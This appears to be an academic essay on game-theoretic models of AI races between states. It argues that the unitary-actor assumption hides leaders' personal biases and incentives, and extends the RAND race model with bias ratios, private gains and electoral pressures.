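# The Unitary-Actor Assumption in Models of AI Races Between States

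## States as single players in AI race models

The unitary-actor assumption is that a state acts as one decision-maker with one set of preferences. People make this assumption in ordinary speech when they say that Beijing wants something or that Washington is worried. Scholars of international relations make it deliberately, because it turns a rivalry between two enormous organisations into a two-player game they can solve. Race models, in which rivals choose between speed and safety while competing to be first with a technology, usually start from this assumption. In recent models the technology is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks that matter to an economy or an army, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than people at nearly all such tasks.

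Modellers of AI races know that states are not single minds, and some list this among their models' limitations. A government includes a leader who may want another term, military services with budgets to defend, and intelligence agencies, and companies outside it depend partly on its decisions. Modellers leave all of this out to keep the mathematics manageable. How much this omission matters depends on what the unitary-actor assumption does in a given model, which is easiest to see in a simple one.

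### The RAND model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built such a model for RAND, a non-profit American research organisation that advises policymakers. Two countries each make one choice without knowing the other's. They can pick baseline development, with normal effort at reducing risk, or accelerated development, which is faster because it moves resources away from risk reduction. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff A. The other receives B, which is smaller but still positive, since a country can adopt a technology it did not invent. The difference, A − B, is the first-mover advantage.

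If both countries accelerate, or neither does, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other still wins with probability x, which is between 0 and 0.5.

If either country accelerates, both also bear a shared disaster cost, c. This represents the expected damage from misuse (such as new biological weapons), from AI that escapes human control, and from conflict between great powers. A country cannot avoid c by being cautious alone, and both countries bear it even if the cautious one wins.

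Suppose the rival stays at baseline. A country that does the same can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. If it accelerates instead, it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting one from the other, acceleration pays when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is how much accelerating raises the state's chance of winning, multiplied by how much better it is to win than to lose. The right side is what the state loses by accelerating.

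If the rival accelerates, the country suffers the disaster loss c whatever it does, so accelerating beats staying at baseline by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is always positive. A country that expects its rival to race will therefore race too, however large c is.

If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the left side of the inequality is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. The table shows what one country can expect for two values of c, one below 1.6 and one above it.

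| This country's choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if c = 1.2 | Payoff if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 4.8 | 4.0 |

With c = 1.2 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Accelerating is better whether the rival is cautious (6.4 against 6) or racing (4.8 against 3.2), so both countries accelerate and get 4.8 each, when mutual caution would have given them 6. With c = 2 it becomes a coordination game. Caution is now the better response to a cautious rival (6 against 5.6), so mutual caution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. Mutual acceleration, at 4 each, is also an equilibrium. Which one the countries reach depends on what each expects of the other, which is why Abraham and colleagues put so much weight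 on verification and a common understanding of the risks.

They also extend the game over many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and in the meantime the countries collect returns from ordinary progress in AI: C each if both stay at baseline, D each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country fixes its strategy for good at the start, mutual caution is stable when

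((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

With c = 1.2 and p = 0.9, the left side is about 0.04, so even in what was a prisoner's dilemma, caution holds as long as its interim payoff is slightly higher than that of racing ahead alone. If AGI is more likely to arrive soon, with p = 0.5, the required margin is nine times as large, at 0.4. Caution is easier to sustain when countries can react to each other's past moves. They can threaten to answer one act of acceleration by accelerating permanently, and when p is close enough to 1, the threat works as long as C is larger than D, even if racing alone would give the highest short-run payoff.

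### Enmity, information and laggards

An earlier, much-cited model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published as a journal article in 2016), has "teams" rather than states competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, and its score is its capability minus that level. The highest score wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, where μ measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for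 five. Halving the enmity between the two teams leads both to choose full safety. If the two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds, because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. Abraham and colleagues call the teams countries when they summarise this work. This doesn't change the mathematics, because each team was already a single player with a single scale of values.

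*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models a contest between states whose knowledge of the technology grows by chance from period to period. In any period a state may wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both sides. In a worked case with low enmity and one state ahead, both states always deploy at full power if doing so carries less than about a 17 per cent chance of disaster. Between 17 and 20 per cent the laggard may hold back, and above 20 per cent the leader may too. Safety research that cuts the danger from 21 to 16 per cent can therefore lead both states to deploy and raise the total risk, an effect the paper calls risk compensation. The effect of a closer race depends on enmity and on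 how far behind the laggard is. When enmity is high and the laggard is not hopelessly behind, the laggard gambles, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits, and a closer race is more dangerous.

### Where the assumption enters

The RAND model makes this assumption from the start. Abraham and colleagues set aside the tactics of individual firms and "assume that countries guide these choices". They later say more explicitly that governments set national priorities and each country's companies follow them. This is a strong assumption for the United States, where private companies build the most advanced systems. It requires that the government can tell these companies to slow down as well as speed up, and that they will obey.

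The payoffs also rest on a second assumption, which is more important here. Each state has one A, one B and one c, and whoever makes the state's choice receives all three. A leader who decides to accelerate therefore gets the full benefit of a better chance of winning and bears the nation's full share of the disaster. Even if companies obeyed the government perfectly, this assumption could be false, because the government's leaders might stand to gain or lose something different from the country as a whole.

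The RAND researchers suggest giving the two countries different payoffs, letting them hold private information or different perceptions, and adding players, including other states and private firms. These extensions would make the game richer, but each state would still be a single player. A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), keeps this convention and models the United States and China as the two primary actors in a series of games. Cooperation would bring both the fastest growth, but in the one-shot game each sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, which make matters worse.

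Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, state their premises more openly than most. They model states as rational agents that put survival first, a view known in international relations as defensive realism. They adopt this view without defending it, to show that the assumptions behind the case for racing support a different conclusion. If ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, they argue, then a race invites preemptive attack and makes a loss of control both more likely and more damaging. States would then face the coordination game that Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and will race only if it expects the other to.

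Their third danger is domestic. The few people who controlled an ASI, whether in a company, a project office or the national security establishment, would hold a decisive advantage over their own country, and a coup would become far easier. Katzke and Futerman count this among the reasons why the United States and China would both prefer not to build ASI. That is correct for the state as a whole, but the people who ended up in control would gain enormously, and they might well be the ones advising on whether to proceed. A model with one player per state fits this case badly because it includes the country's loss but not their gain.

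*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) models two states that each choose between racing to build ASI and pausing. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Each state's choice depends on how bad it thinks an uncontrolled ASI would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build ASI. By the paper's formulas, both states race if they think catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those thresholds, it is stable for both to race or for both to pause. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the first threshold to about 0.8.

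The paper's case for a moratorium therefore depends on a number for the state's perception of the catastrophe, which raises the question of whose perception that is. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters from researchers and polls of the public as evidence that this perception is rising. In one poll, 61 per cent of Americans thought that AI poses risks to humanity. They concede that such concern may not carry over into policy, but point to the safety summits and government institutes that followed it. Institutes and declarations are weaker evidence than a decision to give up a lead would be. The officials who would make that decision may weigh the risk quite differently from scientists or the public.

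Roussel and colleagues list "nested games" among their limitations. They write that nations are not really rational actors, because policy results from the actions of many people who are playing their own games against one another inside each country. Their example is the American electoral cycle. The party that holds the White House tries to keep it at an election every four years, so it gives weight to short-term decisions that may contradict what would be rational for the nation over the long term. This matters for the many-round version of the RAND model, where caution survives because the players care about distant rounds. A president has at most eight years in office and may doubt that a successor will honour the bargain, so he or she may care less about those rounds than a state that could last for centuries would. Roussel and colleagues suggest the idea for future work but do not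 include it in their equations.

Actual policy gives some reason to question whether a state acts as a single player. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe that the Trump administration has said it is determined to win an AI race with China but has repeatedly loosened the export controls that keep advanced chips from China. They conclude that the US government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. Both policies could be parts of one subtle plan, but it is at least as plausible that different people, with different stakes, prevailed on each.

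### Unity and rationality

Critics of race models often complain that states are not rational when they mean that states are not single actors. The rational-actor assumption is that a decision-maker picks the option that best serves its preferences. The unitary-actor assumption concerns how many decision-makers there are and whose preferences count.

The assumptions of unity and rationality can fail independently. A dictator who makes every decision himself but badly misjudges his rival gives his country unity without rationality. A cabinet whose ministers each choose well for their own departments has rationality without unity, and it may produce a policy that no minister would have chosen alone. Abraham and colleagues note in a footnote that they assume rational players, and they refer readers to the economist Thomas Schelling for cases where this may not hold. They include no similar note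 on unity.

A government that races because it underestimates c needs a different remedy from one that races because its leaders expect others to bear c. In the first case, better evidence about c should slow the government down, so the hope expressed in the RAND report for a shared assessment of the risks makes good sense. In the second, even perfect information will not change the decision, because the leaders have already correctly weighed the costs and benefits to themselves.

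### The national optimum and the joint optimum

The RAND model shows that two states can race towards a disaster both would rather avoid even when nothing has gone wrong inside either of them. With c = 1.2, accelerating is the national optimum for both states, meaning the choice that best serves each state as a whole given what its rival does. They end up with 4.8 each.

In this model, the joint optimum, meaning the pair of choices that gives the two states the highest combined payoff, is always mutual caution. The two prizes add up to A + B, or 12 in the example, whoever wins. Acceleration by one or both states can therefore shift the chance of winning the larger prize from one state to the other, but it cannot raise the total, and it subtracts 2c. Mutual caution yields 12, and every other combination yields 9.6 when c = 1.2 and 8 when c = 2.

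Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of an artificial superintelligence (ASI) if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States cares only about its own survival and regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control, it will build the ASI, even though doing so puts all of humanity at risk. They contrast this with the view of the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run any risk that the first atomic test would end mankind.

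Evidence of distorted decisions at home would therefore be a departure from the national optimum, not a race that is bad for the world. When c = 2 and the rival is visibly staying at baseline, the national optimum is to stay at baseline too, for a payoff of 6. A state that accelerates anyway loses 0.4. Misjudgement could explain that, and so could the interests of somebody inside the state who does not feel the loss. Domestic interests that distort national policy need not make it more dangerous. With c = 1.2 and a cautious rival, a state that stays at baseline gives up 0.4, and the world is better off for it.

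The idea of a national optimum has its own weakness, because it requires adding up the gains and losses of people who disagree about what counts as a gain or a loss. The national optimum is used here as a benchmark to compare with what particular people want.

### Allison's three models

The critique of treating states as single players long predates AI race models. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, gave it its classic form in a 1969 article, "Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis", and a 1971 book, *Essence of Decision*. He used three models of government in turn to explain why the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962, why the United States responded with a blockade, and why the Soviet Union then removed the missiles.

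An analyst using what Allison called the rational policy model treats the government as one purposeful agent, lists its goals and options, and shows that it picked the best option. On this view, the United States chose to blockade Cuba because a blockade showed more resolve than a protest and was less dangerous than an air strike.

The organisational process model replaces the single agent with a loose collection of large organisations, each following its own routines. Soviet crews laid out their missile sites in Cuba much as they did at home and did little to camouflage them, which let American analysts recognise the sites in aerial photographs. This behaviour fits military units following standard procedures much better than it fits a single agent intent on secrecy.

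In the bureaucratic politics model, policy results from bargaining among officials with different jobs, interests and degrees of influence. On this model, the blockade came out of several days' argument, in which the military chiefs pressed for an air strike while a group around the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, came to favour a more limited response. Political scientists have since disputed how much of the Cuban case the two alternatives explain, but the distinctions are still used.

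Race models extend the rational policy model into a game by adding a rival that reasons in the same way. In the organisational alternative, a state may accelerate without deciding to at the time, because a programme it started years ago keeps running. In the bureaucratic alternative, everyone involved may choose rationally, but the state is no longer a single actor.

James Fearon, also a political scientist, made a narrower point in 1995 that applies almost directly to AI. His article "Rationalist Explanations for War" asked why states fight destructive wars when a bargain would usually leave both better off. He noted in passing that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, so war can be rational for a leader even when it ruins the country. He thought this mattered a great deal in practice, but he set it aside because his subject was states that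 act as one. The RAND model omits it too, since it has a single cost c for each state. With A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.3 and a true national cost of c = 2, a country facing a cautious rival does best to stay at baseline. A president who expects to share fully in the first-mover advantage, but to feel only 1.2 of that cost, accelerates because the expected gain of 1.6 exceeds 1.2.

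## Adding decision-makers with stakes of their own

In an AI race, a decision-maker's bias ratio, r, is the weight he or she gives to the gains of racing divided by the weight given to the shared disaster. A ratio of 1 means no bias. A president who counts the whole first-mover advantage, but only 1.2 of a disaster cost of 2, gives the gains their full weight and the disaster 60 per cent of its weight, so r is 1 divided by 0.6, or about 1.67. Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War* (2007), used a ratio of this kind to explain why some leaders start wars that their countries would do better to avoid.

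Abraham and colleagues' game has no decision-maker with stakes of their own. The thresholds below come from adding one, and they are not RAND results. The extended game still has one decision-maker per state and changes only whose gains and losses that person counts. It does not model how several people with different stakes settle on one policy.

### The bias ratio in the RAND game

Suppose the decision-maker values an outcome at r times the country's expected prize, minus c if either country accelerates. Against a cautious rival, he or she then accelerates when

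r(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, this becomes 1.6r > c, so the tipping point is r = c/1.6.

If c = 2, the tipping point is r = 1.25. An unbiased leader can stay cautious as long as the rival does. A leader with r = 1.5 values mutual caution at 1.5 × 6 = 9 and racing ahead alone at 1.5 × 7.6 − 2 = 9.4, so she races, although her country's payoff falls from 6 to 5.6. If the rival races, she races too, because racing is worth 7 to her and caution 4.6. Any r above 1.25 makes racing her best choice whatever the rival does.

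If c = 1.2, the tipping point is 0.75. Two unbiased leaders are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. Mutual caution becomes stable if both leaders have an r below 0.75. At r = 0.7, each values mutual caution at 4.2 and racing ahead alone at 4.12. Both need a low r, because an unbiased leader would still accelerate.

How much bias it takes to change a policy depends on how close the national decision is. At c = 1.7, a ratio r of 1.07 is enough to start a race, while at c = 8, r must exceed 5. Changing r has no effect on the reply to a racing rival, because c is already lost and accelerating is worth 1.6r more than caution. This gain is positive for anybody who sees any value in winning.

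A later expected arrival of AGI leaves room for more bias if mutual caution earns more than racing in the meantime. Suppose, in the many-round version of the game, that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, that mutual caution earns each country 0.1 more per round from ordinary progress in AI than racing ahead alone, and that each side fixes its strategy at the start. If the leader applies r to these interim returns as well, caution with c = 2 stays stable up to a ratio of about 2.9, instead of 1.25. If the chance of AGI is 50% in each round, the ceiling drops to 1.33. But if racing ahead alone earns 0.1 more per round and the chance of AGI is again 10%, the ceiling is 0.8, so even an unbiased leader accelerates. This may be the more realistic case, since a country that moves faster usually has better products to sell before AGI arrives.

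### One biased state is enough

Let c = 2 again, and suppose that one country has a leader with r = 1.5 and the other has an unbiased leader who knows this. The unbiased leader expects her rival to accelerate. Her country gets 2.4 if she stays at baseline and 4 if she accelerates, so she accelerates too. Each country gets 4, but would have gotten 6 if both had stayed at baseline. The biased leader's choice would have lowered that leader's own country's payoff by only 0.4 if the rival had stayed at baseline, but because the rival responds, it lowers each country's payoff by 2.

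The biased leader also prefers mutual caution, which she values at 9, to a mutual race, which she values at 7. This holds at any r, even 50, because two racing countries cancel each other's advantage and are left with the disaster cost. This kind of bias makes unenforced restraint collapse, but it does not prevent a treaty on mutual caution if verification is good enough to stop both sides from cheating.

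The rival's reply follows from an assumption in the RAND model that one accelerating country triggers the whole of c, so a second one does no further damage. Abraham and colleagues list this among their limitations and note that two accelerating countries may create more risk than one. Let d be the extra cost that each country bears when the second one joins in. The best reply to a racing rival is then to accelerate only if 1.6r > d. With d = 1, an unbiased leader still follows a biased one into the race. With d = 2, she does better to stay cautious, which gives a payoff of 2.4 instead of 2. The biased leader's country gets 5.6, close to the 6 of mutual caution, and the cautious rival bears most of the harm. Together, the two countries get 4 less than under mutual caution, but they would have got 8 less if the rival had joined the race.

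Roussel and colleagues relax the same assumption differently. In their model the danger depends on how careful the winner was, so a country that pauses while its rival races removes the risk in the cases where it wins anyway. When two states are equally capable and the rival pauses, an unbiased leader also pauses if a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If the rival races, that threshold rises to about 8.9. A bias ratio of r multiplies both thresholds by r. If catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe victory is good, a leader needs a bias ratio above 3.1 to race against a pausing rival, and an unbiased rival then races too. If it is ten times as bad, she needs a bias ratio above 6.3, and the unbiased rival keeps pausing. One biased state is therefore enough to start a mutual race when catastrophe is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe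 victory is good, but not when it is worse than that.

Roussel and colleagues also find a case they call Subversion, in which the leading state pauses and the trailing state races. The leading state has a good chance of winning without cutting corners and much to lose from a catastrophe. By their formulas, this happens when the lead is twice their measure of uncertainty and catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If catastrophe is twice as bad, a ratio of 1.5 in the leading state is enough to make both states race. The trailing state's decision to race is thus more dangerous when the leading state has a biased government.

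### Private gain

Some personal stakes don't depend on who wins the race. A minister may be promoted for launching a crash programme, or lose her seat for approving a dangerous one, before anybody knows whether the country will be first. The private gain, k, is what a decision-maker personally gains or loses from accelerating, regardless of what the state gains. With r = 1, she accelerates against a cautious rival if 1.6 + k > c and against a racing rival if 1.6 + k > 0. When both distortions are present, 1.6r replaces 1.6 in each condition.

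| Decision-maker | Accelerates against a cautious rival if | Accelerates against a racing rival if |
|---|---|---|
| No bias, no private gain | 1.6 > c | always |
| Bias ratio r | 1.6r > c | always |
| Private gain k | 1.6 + k > c | 1.6 + k > 0 |
| Both | 1.6r + k > c | 1.6r + k > 0 |

At c = 2, a private gain above 0.4 makes acceleration a leader's best choice whatever the rival does. At c = 1.2, mutual caution becomes stable if both leaders would lose more than 0.4 by accelerating. If k is below −1.6, a leader stays cautious even when the rival is racing, which cannot happen in the RAND model.

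Whether that restraint helps depends on c. At c = 2, an unbiased rival who knows that the other leader will never accelerate has no reason to accelerate either. Mutual caution is then the only equilibrium, so the problem of coordinating on it disappears. At c = 1.2, the rival accelerates alone and gets a payoff of 6.4, while the restrained leader's country gets 3.2 instead of the 4.8 it would have got by racing.

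The size of k depends on how much the decision-maker cares about the national result, because k is her personal reward divided by the weight she gives the nation's payoff. An official who feels 1 per cent of her country's gains and losses, and who values a promotion at 0.005 on the same scale, has a k of 0.5. That is enough to start a race at c = 2, although the promotion is tiny compared with the national stakes.

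Multiplying A, B and c by 100 leaves the tipping point for r at 1.25 but raises the tipping point for the private gain from 0.4 to 40. A biased view of the stakes therefore matters just as much when the stakes are enormous. Personal rewards of a fixed size matter less, unless the person who collects them hardly feels the national stakes.

Private gain can also defeat an agreement that bias alone would leave intact. With c = 2 and no possibility of cheating, a leader with r = 1 compares 6 from mutual caution with 4 + k from a mutual race, so she prefers the race if k is above 2. The rival country would pay at most 2 in compensation, because that is all it loses from the race, so it cannot buy off a leader whose k exceeds 4. Verifying compliance would not help, because this leader does not want the treaty.

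Models of international crises already combine the two kinds of distortion. *Domestic constraints in crisis bargaining* (Liu, 2022) models two leaders who negotiate for their states and have private information about what war would bring. The leaders' payoffs from war and peace differ from their states' because of political bias and audience costs, which are the penalties leaders face at home for backing down from public threats.

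### Jackson and Morelli on bias and war

Jackson and Morelli give each country some wealth and one decision-maker, who may be a monarch, an executive, or the median member of a ruling group or of the electorate. War costs each country a share of its wealth, and the winner also takes a share of the loser's. The decision-maker holds a fraction of her country's wealth and would receive a fraction of any spoils. Her bias ratio is her fraction of the spoils divided by her fraction of the wealth, so a ruler who holds 10 per cent of the wealth but would take 30 per cent of the spoils has a ratio of 3.

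Jackson and Morelli interpret the ratio broadly. A leader may want personal glory or power, expect to win re-election more easily in wartime, or have friends whose companies would profit. Generals who run a government may want to keep their troops occupied. The ratio can also fall below 1 if a politician fears that a lost war would end her career. They represent all these motives with one financial ratio, which keeps the mathematics simple but hides the difference between r and k.

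In the main example, each country has wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War destroys 10 per cent of each country's wealth, and the winner takes 40 per cent of the loser's. A country that attacks has an expected gain of 20 (half of 40) and an expected loss of 30 (the 10 that war destroys plus half of 40). Its leader wants war if 20r > 30, which means the ratio r must be above 1.5. In this model r applies only to the spoils, and the leader gives the possible loss of her own country's wealth its normal weight.

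One country can also offer the other money or territory to stay at peace, and Jackson and Morelli first assume that the recipient will keep its word. Two unbiased leaders then never fight. At most one of them wants war, and because war destroys wealth, the other can always offer enough to make peace the better deal. Jackson and Morelli call this "unbiased peace" and suggest that it may explain why democracies rarely fight each other, hypothesizing that democratic leaders are less biased than dictators. They do not measure leaders' bias, and they leave an empirical test to future work.

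Bias can make a leader demand a larger transfer for peace than the other side will pay. In the example, war leaves an unbiased leader's country with 90 on average, so she will pay up to 10 to avoid it. An opposing leader with a ratio of 2 accepts 5, and one with a ratio of 3 demands exactly 10. At any higher ratio, war is unavoidable. If the paying leader is also biased, she offers less. With a ratio of 1.2 she offers no more than 6, so no transfer can prevent war once the other leader's ratio passes about 2.1. If both ratios are above 1.5, both leaders want war and neither will offer a transfer. These results hold even though each side knows the odds, the costs and the other's intentions.

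Payments are less likely to secure peace when the recipient cannot commit to it, because they change the balance of power. Jackson and Morelli give an example in which a leader with a bias ratio of 4 faces an unbiased one. Paying her 10 raises her chance of winning from a half to three quarters, so she takes the money and attacks. Paying her 8 barely changes her chance, so she keeps the peace. A concession in an AI race could also lead the recipient to attack if it consisted of advanced chips or technical knowledge, since these would raise the recipient's chance of winning.

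A leader who goes to war has an even chance of taking something from the other country, whereas in the RAND race each country has the same chance of being first whether both accelerate or both are cautious. That is why a high r can make war unavoidable in Jackson and Morelli's model even when treaties are binding, while in the extended RAND game a high k is needed to make the race unavoidable under binding treaties.

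### Why citizens might want a biased leader

Jackson and Morelli find that if transfers are impossible, a representative citizen always wants an unbiased leader, who will make the decisions the citizen would have made. When a country can extract payments, the citizen may prefer a hawk. Suppose each country in the example chooses between an unbiased leader, with a ratio of 1, and a hawk, with a ratio of 3. If both choose unbiased leaders, each country has 100. A hawk facing an unbiased leader extracts 10, so her country has 110 and the other has 90. Two hawks go to war, and each country can expect 90. Citizens therefore gain by choosing a hawk if the other country has an unbiased leader, and can expect 90 with either choice if it has a hawk.

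More generally, Jackson and Morelli show that in every equilibrium that avoids war, neither leader has a ratio below 1 and at least one has a ratio above 1. There can also be equilibria in which each country picks an extreme leader only because it expects the other to, and war follows, but they think these are less plausible.

Choosing a hawk is dangerous under uncertainty. In a further example, the winner's share of the loser's wealth may be 40 or 60 per cent, and the citizens of one country must choose their leader before they know which. A ratio of 3 extracts the most if the share is 40 per cent but causes a war if it is 60. A ratio of 2 always keeps the peace but extracts only 5 in the 40 per cent case. The citizens do better with the higher ratio if the chance of the 40 per cent case is above four in five, so they may knowingly accept an almost 20 per cent chance of war. Krainin and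 Slinkman (2017) extended the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time. In their version, a country that can select its leader always selects one biased towards war, and war sometimes comes only after a long delay.

Strategic delegation means choosing an agent whose preferences differ from one's own in order to gain an advantage over a rival. The idea goes back to Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which argues that bargaining power is often the power to bind oneself. A buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house can get it for $16,000 if he first makes an enforceable bet that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays any more, and lets the seller see the bet. A bargaining agent can bind a party in the same way, either by carrying instructions that are hard to change or by having incentives of his own. Schelling gives the example of a car insurance company, which can threaten to go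 to court more convincingly than a private motorist can because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

Schelling attached two conditions to this. The other side must be able to see the commitment, or the side making it only loses flexibility. And the two sides must not commit to incompatible positions, or they reach a stalemate. A government that appoints a hawk to run its AI programme gains nothing if the rival doesn't notice, and two governments that do it at the same time may both regret it.

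In the extended RAND game, a hawk never helps the country that appoints her. At c = 2, her country gets 4 instead of a possible 6, because the rival responds to her by racing. At c = 1.2, both countries are already racing, so she changes nothing. A moderately dovish leader is a better choice. If each country appoints someone with a ratio below 0.75, and the two can settle on mutual caution, both get 6 instead of 4.8. If only one country does so, it loses nothing, because its leader still races when the rival does. A leader with a k below −1.6 would not protect her country, because she holds back even when the rival races.

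Appointing a hawk becomes attractive if a second racing country adds more danger than the first. Suppose one racer lowers each country's payoff by 1 and a second lowers it by 2 more. The payoff is then 6.6 for racing alone, 3.4 for staying cautious against a racer, and 3 for each country if both race. Each country wants to race only if the other does not, which makes this a game of chicken. Abraham and colleagues discuss chicken in an appendix and treat it as unrealistic, because their model produces it only if the cautious country is more likely to win and either coming second is better than coming first or c is negative. The extra danger from a second racer produces chicken without any of those conditions. A leader whose ratio is above 1.25 races whatever the rival does, so an unbiased rival stays cautious and the hawk's country gets 6.6. If both countries appoint hawks, each gets 3.

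Baliga and Sjöström (2017), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, draw the same distinction in a model of bargaining over a contested resource. Aggression by one side makes aggression more attractive to the other in games with strategic complements, and less attractive in games with strategic substitutes. Whether an advance commitment benefits the side that makes it depends on which kind of game the two sides are in. They find that with risk-averse players, a game has strategic complements if the losses from conflict are small and the first-mover advantage is large, and strategic substitutes otherwise.

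An AI race could have either structure, depending on where the danger comes from. If it comes only from the winner's system, one racer brings 70 per cent of the danger in the running example, because it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and the second racer adds the other 30 per cent. The game then has strategic complements, and a hawk provokes the rival. If the danger comes mainly from a crisis between two powers that each think they are close to winning, it may take two racers to create that danger, and a hawk could be an advantage. The RAND researchers include both dangers in c.

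Citizens can also influence a leader's private gain after she takes office, by deciding what to punish. Ashworth and Ramsay (2019), in *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises*, work out the best rule for citizens who can vote out a leader for accepting a settlement or for starting a war. Under this rule, citizens always punish a leader who starts a crisis and then backs down. Whether they should punish backing down more than going to war depends on the status quo and the costs of war. In the race, voters would be choosing k themselves, and they might sensibly choose one that made their leader more willing to race than they are.

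## Leaders who fear losing office

Nearly every leader wants to stay in power, and this can make them race faster. Leaders get credit for a lead early, voters blame those who fall behind, and a leader who is about to lose office has little left to lose. Wanting to stay in power can also make leaders careful, and studies of elections and war have produced conflicting results on which effect is stronger.

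### Credit now, disaster later

A government can show off a lead in AI within months, for example with a new top-ranked model or a huge data centre. The disaster that Abraham and colleagues call c might come years later, under a different leader. A leader who cares only about her political standing counts the credit for the lead in full, but counts the disaster only if she expects to still be in office to take the blame.

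Suppose she has a 40 per cent chance of still being in office when the political cost comes, for example because she must first win two more elections with a 63 per cent chance in each. Her bias ratio is then 1/0.4 = 2.5. In the running example, she accelerates against a cautious rival whenever c is below 4, whereas an unbiased leader does so only if c is below 1.6.

That figure assumes that the leader gets the credit at once. More generally, r is her chance of being in office for the credit divided by her chance of being in office for the blame. If voters reward her only when AGI arrives, and the disaster comes with it, both chances are 40 per cent and the bias disappears. If the disaster is likely to come first, perhaps as an accident in a rushed project, she might have a 60 per cent chance of being in office for the blame and a 40 per cent chance for the credit, which makes r 0.67. Two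 such leaders could keep to mutual caution at c = 1.2, where unbiased leaders would race. Credit for launching a programme, whether or not it succeeds, belongs in the private gain, k.

Losing votes is also a poor description of what a catastrophe would do to a leader. A disaster that killed most people would probably kill her too, and retirement would not protect her. Let m be the share of c that would reach her in or out of office, and suppose she feels that share in full. The rest damages only her career, so she gives it a weight of 0.4. Her bias ratio is then

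r = 1/(m + 0.4(1 − m)).

When m is zero, r is the original 2.5. It falls to 1.43 if half of the disaster would reach her anyway, and to 1.06 if nine tenths would. At c = 2, she races against a cautious rival only if r is above 1.25, so her short time horizon no longer leads her to do so once m passes two thirds.

Short terms in office distort decisions most for medium-sized disasters, such as a cyberattack that ruins companies or an accident that kills thousands of strangers. They distort decisions about extinction least, if the leader believes in the risk and expects to be alive when it arrives. An 80-year-old leader may discount a catastrophe 15 years away almost as heavily as a politician focused on winning votes would, unless he cares what happens to his country or his grandchildren.

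### Blame for falling behind

Voters can punish caution too. Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström (2011), in *Domestic Political Survival and International Conflict*, cite Neville Chamberlain, who had to resign as British prime minister after appeasing Hitler, as a leader whom citizens replaced for not being aggressive enough. In their model, two leaders each choose between peace and aggression, which could mean building a new weapon, preparing for war or attacking. Each leader knows privately how much aggression would harm her, and each has more reason to be aggressive if the other is.

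Citizens differ as well. Hawks always want aggression and doves never do. Everyone else, including the median citizen, wants to match whatever the other country does. Once both leaders have acted, citizens support their own leader if they would have made the same choice in her place. What happens next depends on the regime:

- In a full democracy the leader needs the median citizen. She loses office if she is peaceful towards an aggressor, and also if she is aggressive towards a peaceful country.
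- In a limited democracy the hawks are numerous enough to keep her in power and the doves are not. She loses office only if she is peaceful towards an aggressor.
- A dictator stays in power whatever happens.

In the model, limited democracies are the most aggressive regimes because their leaders face punishment only for being too soft. A leader of a full democracy is more peaceful than a dictator if she thinks the other side will probably be peaceful, and more aggressive if she thinks it probably won't.

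The same incentives can be added to the RAND game. Suppose c = 2 and a leader is unsure what the rival will do. Accelerating is worth 1.6 to her whether or not the rival races. It adds a disaster cost of 2 only if the rival is cautious, because a racing rival would cause that cost anyway. If she has no fear of losing office, she accelerates when she thinks the chance that the rival is racing is above 20 per cent. If losing office would cost her 1 on the same scale, that threshold falls to 13 per cent under the rules of a limited democracy. Under the rules of a full democracy the threshold is 35 per cent, because she would also risk her office by racing against a cautious rival.

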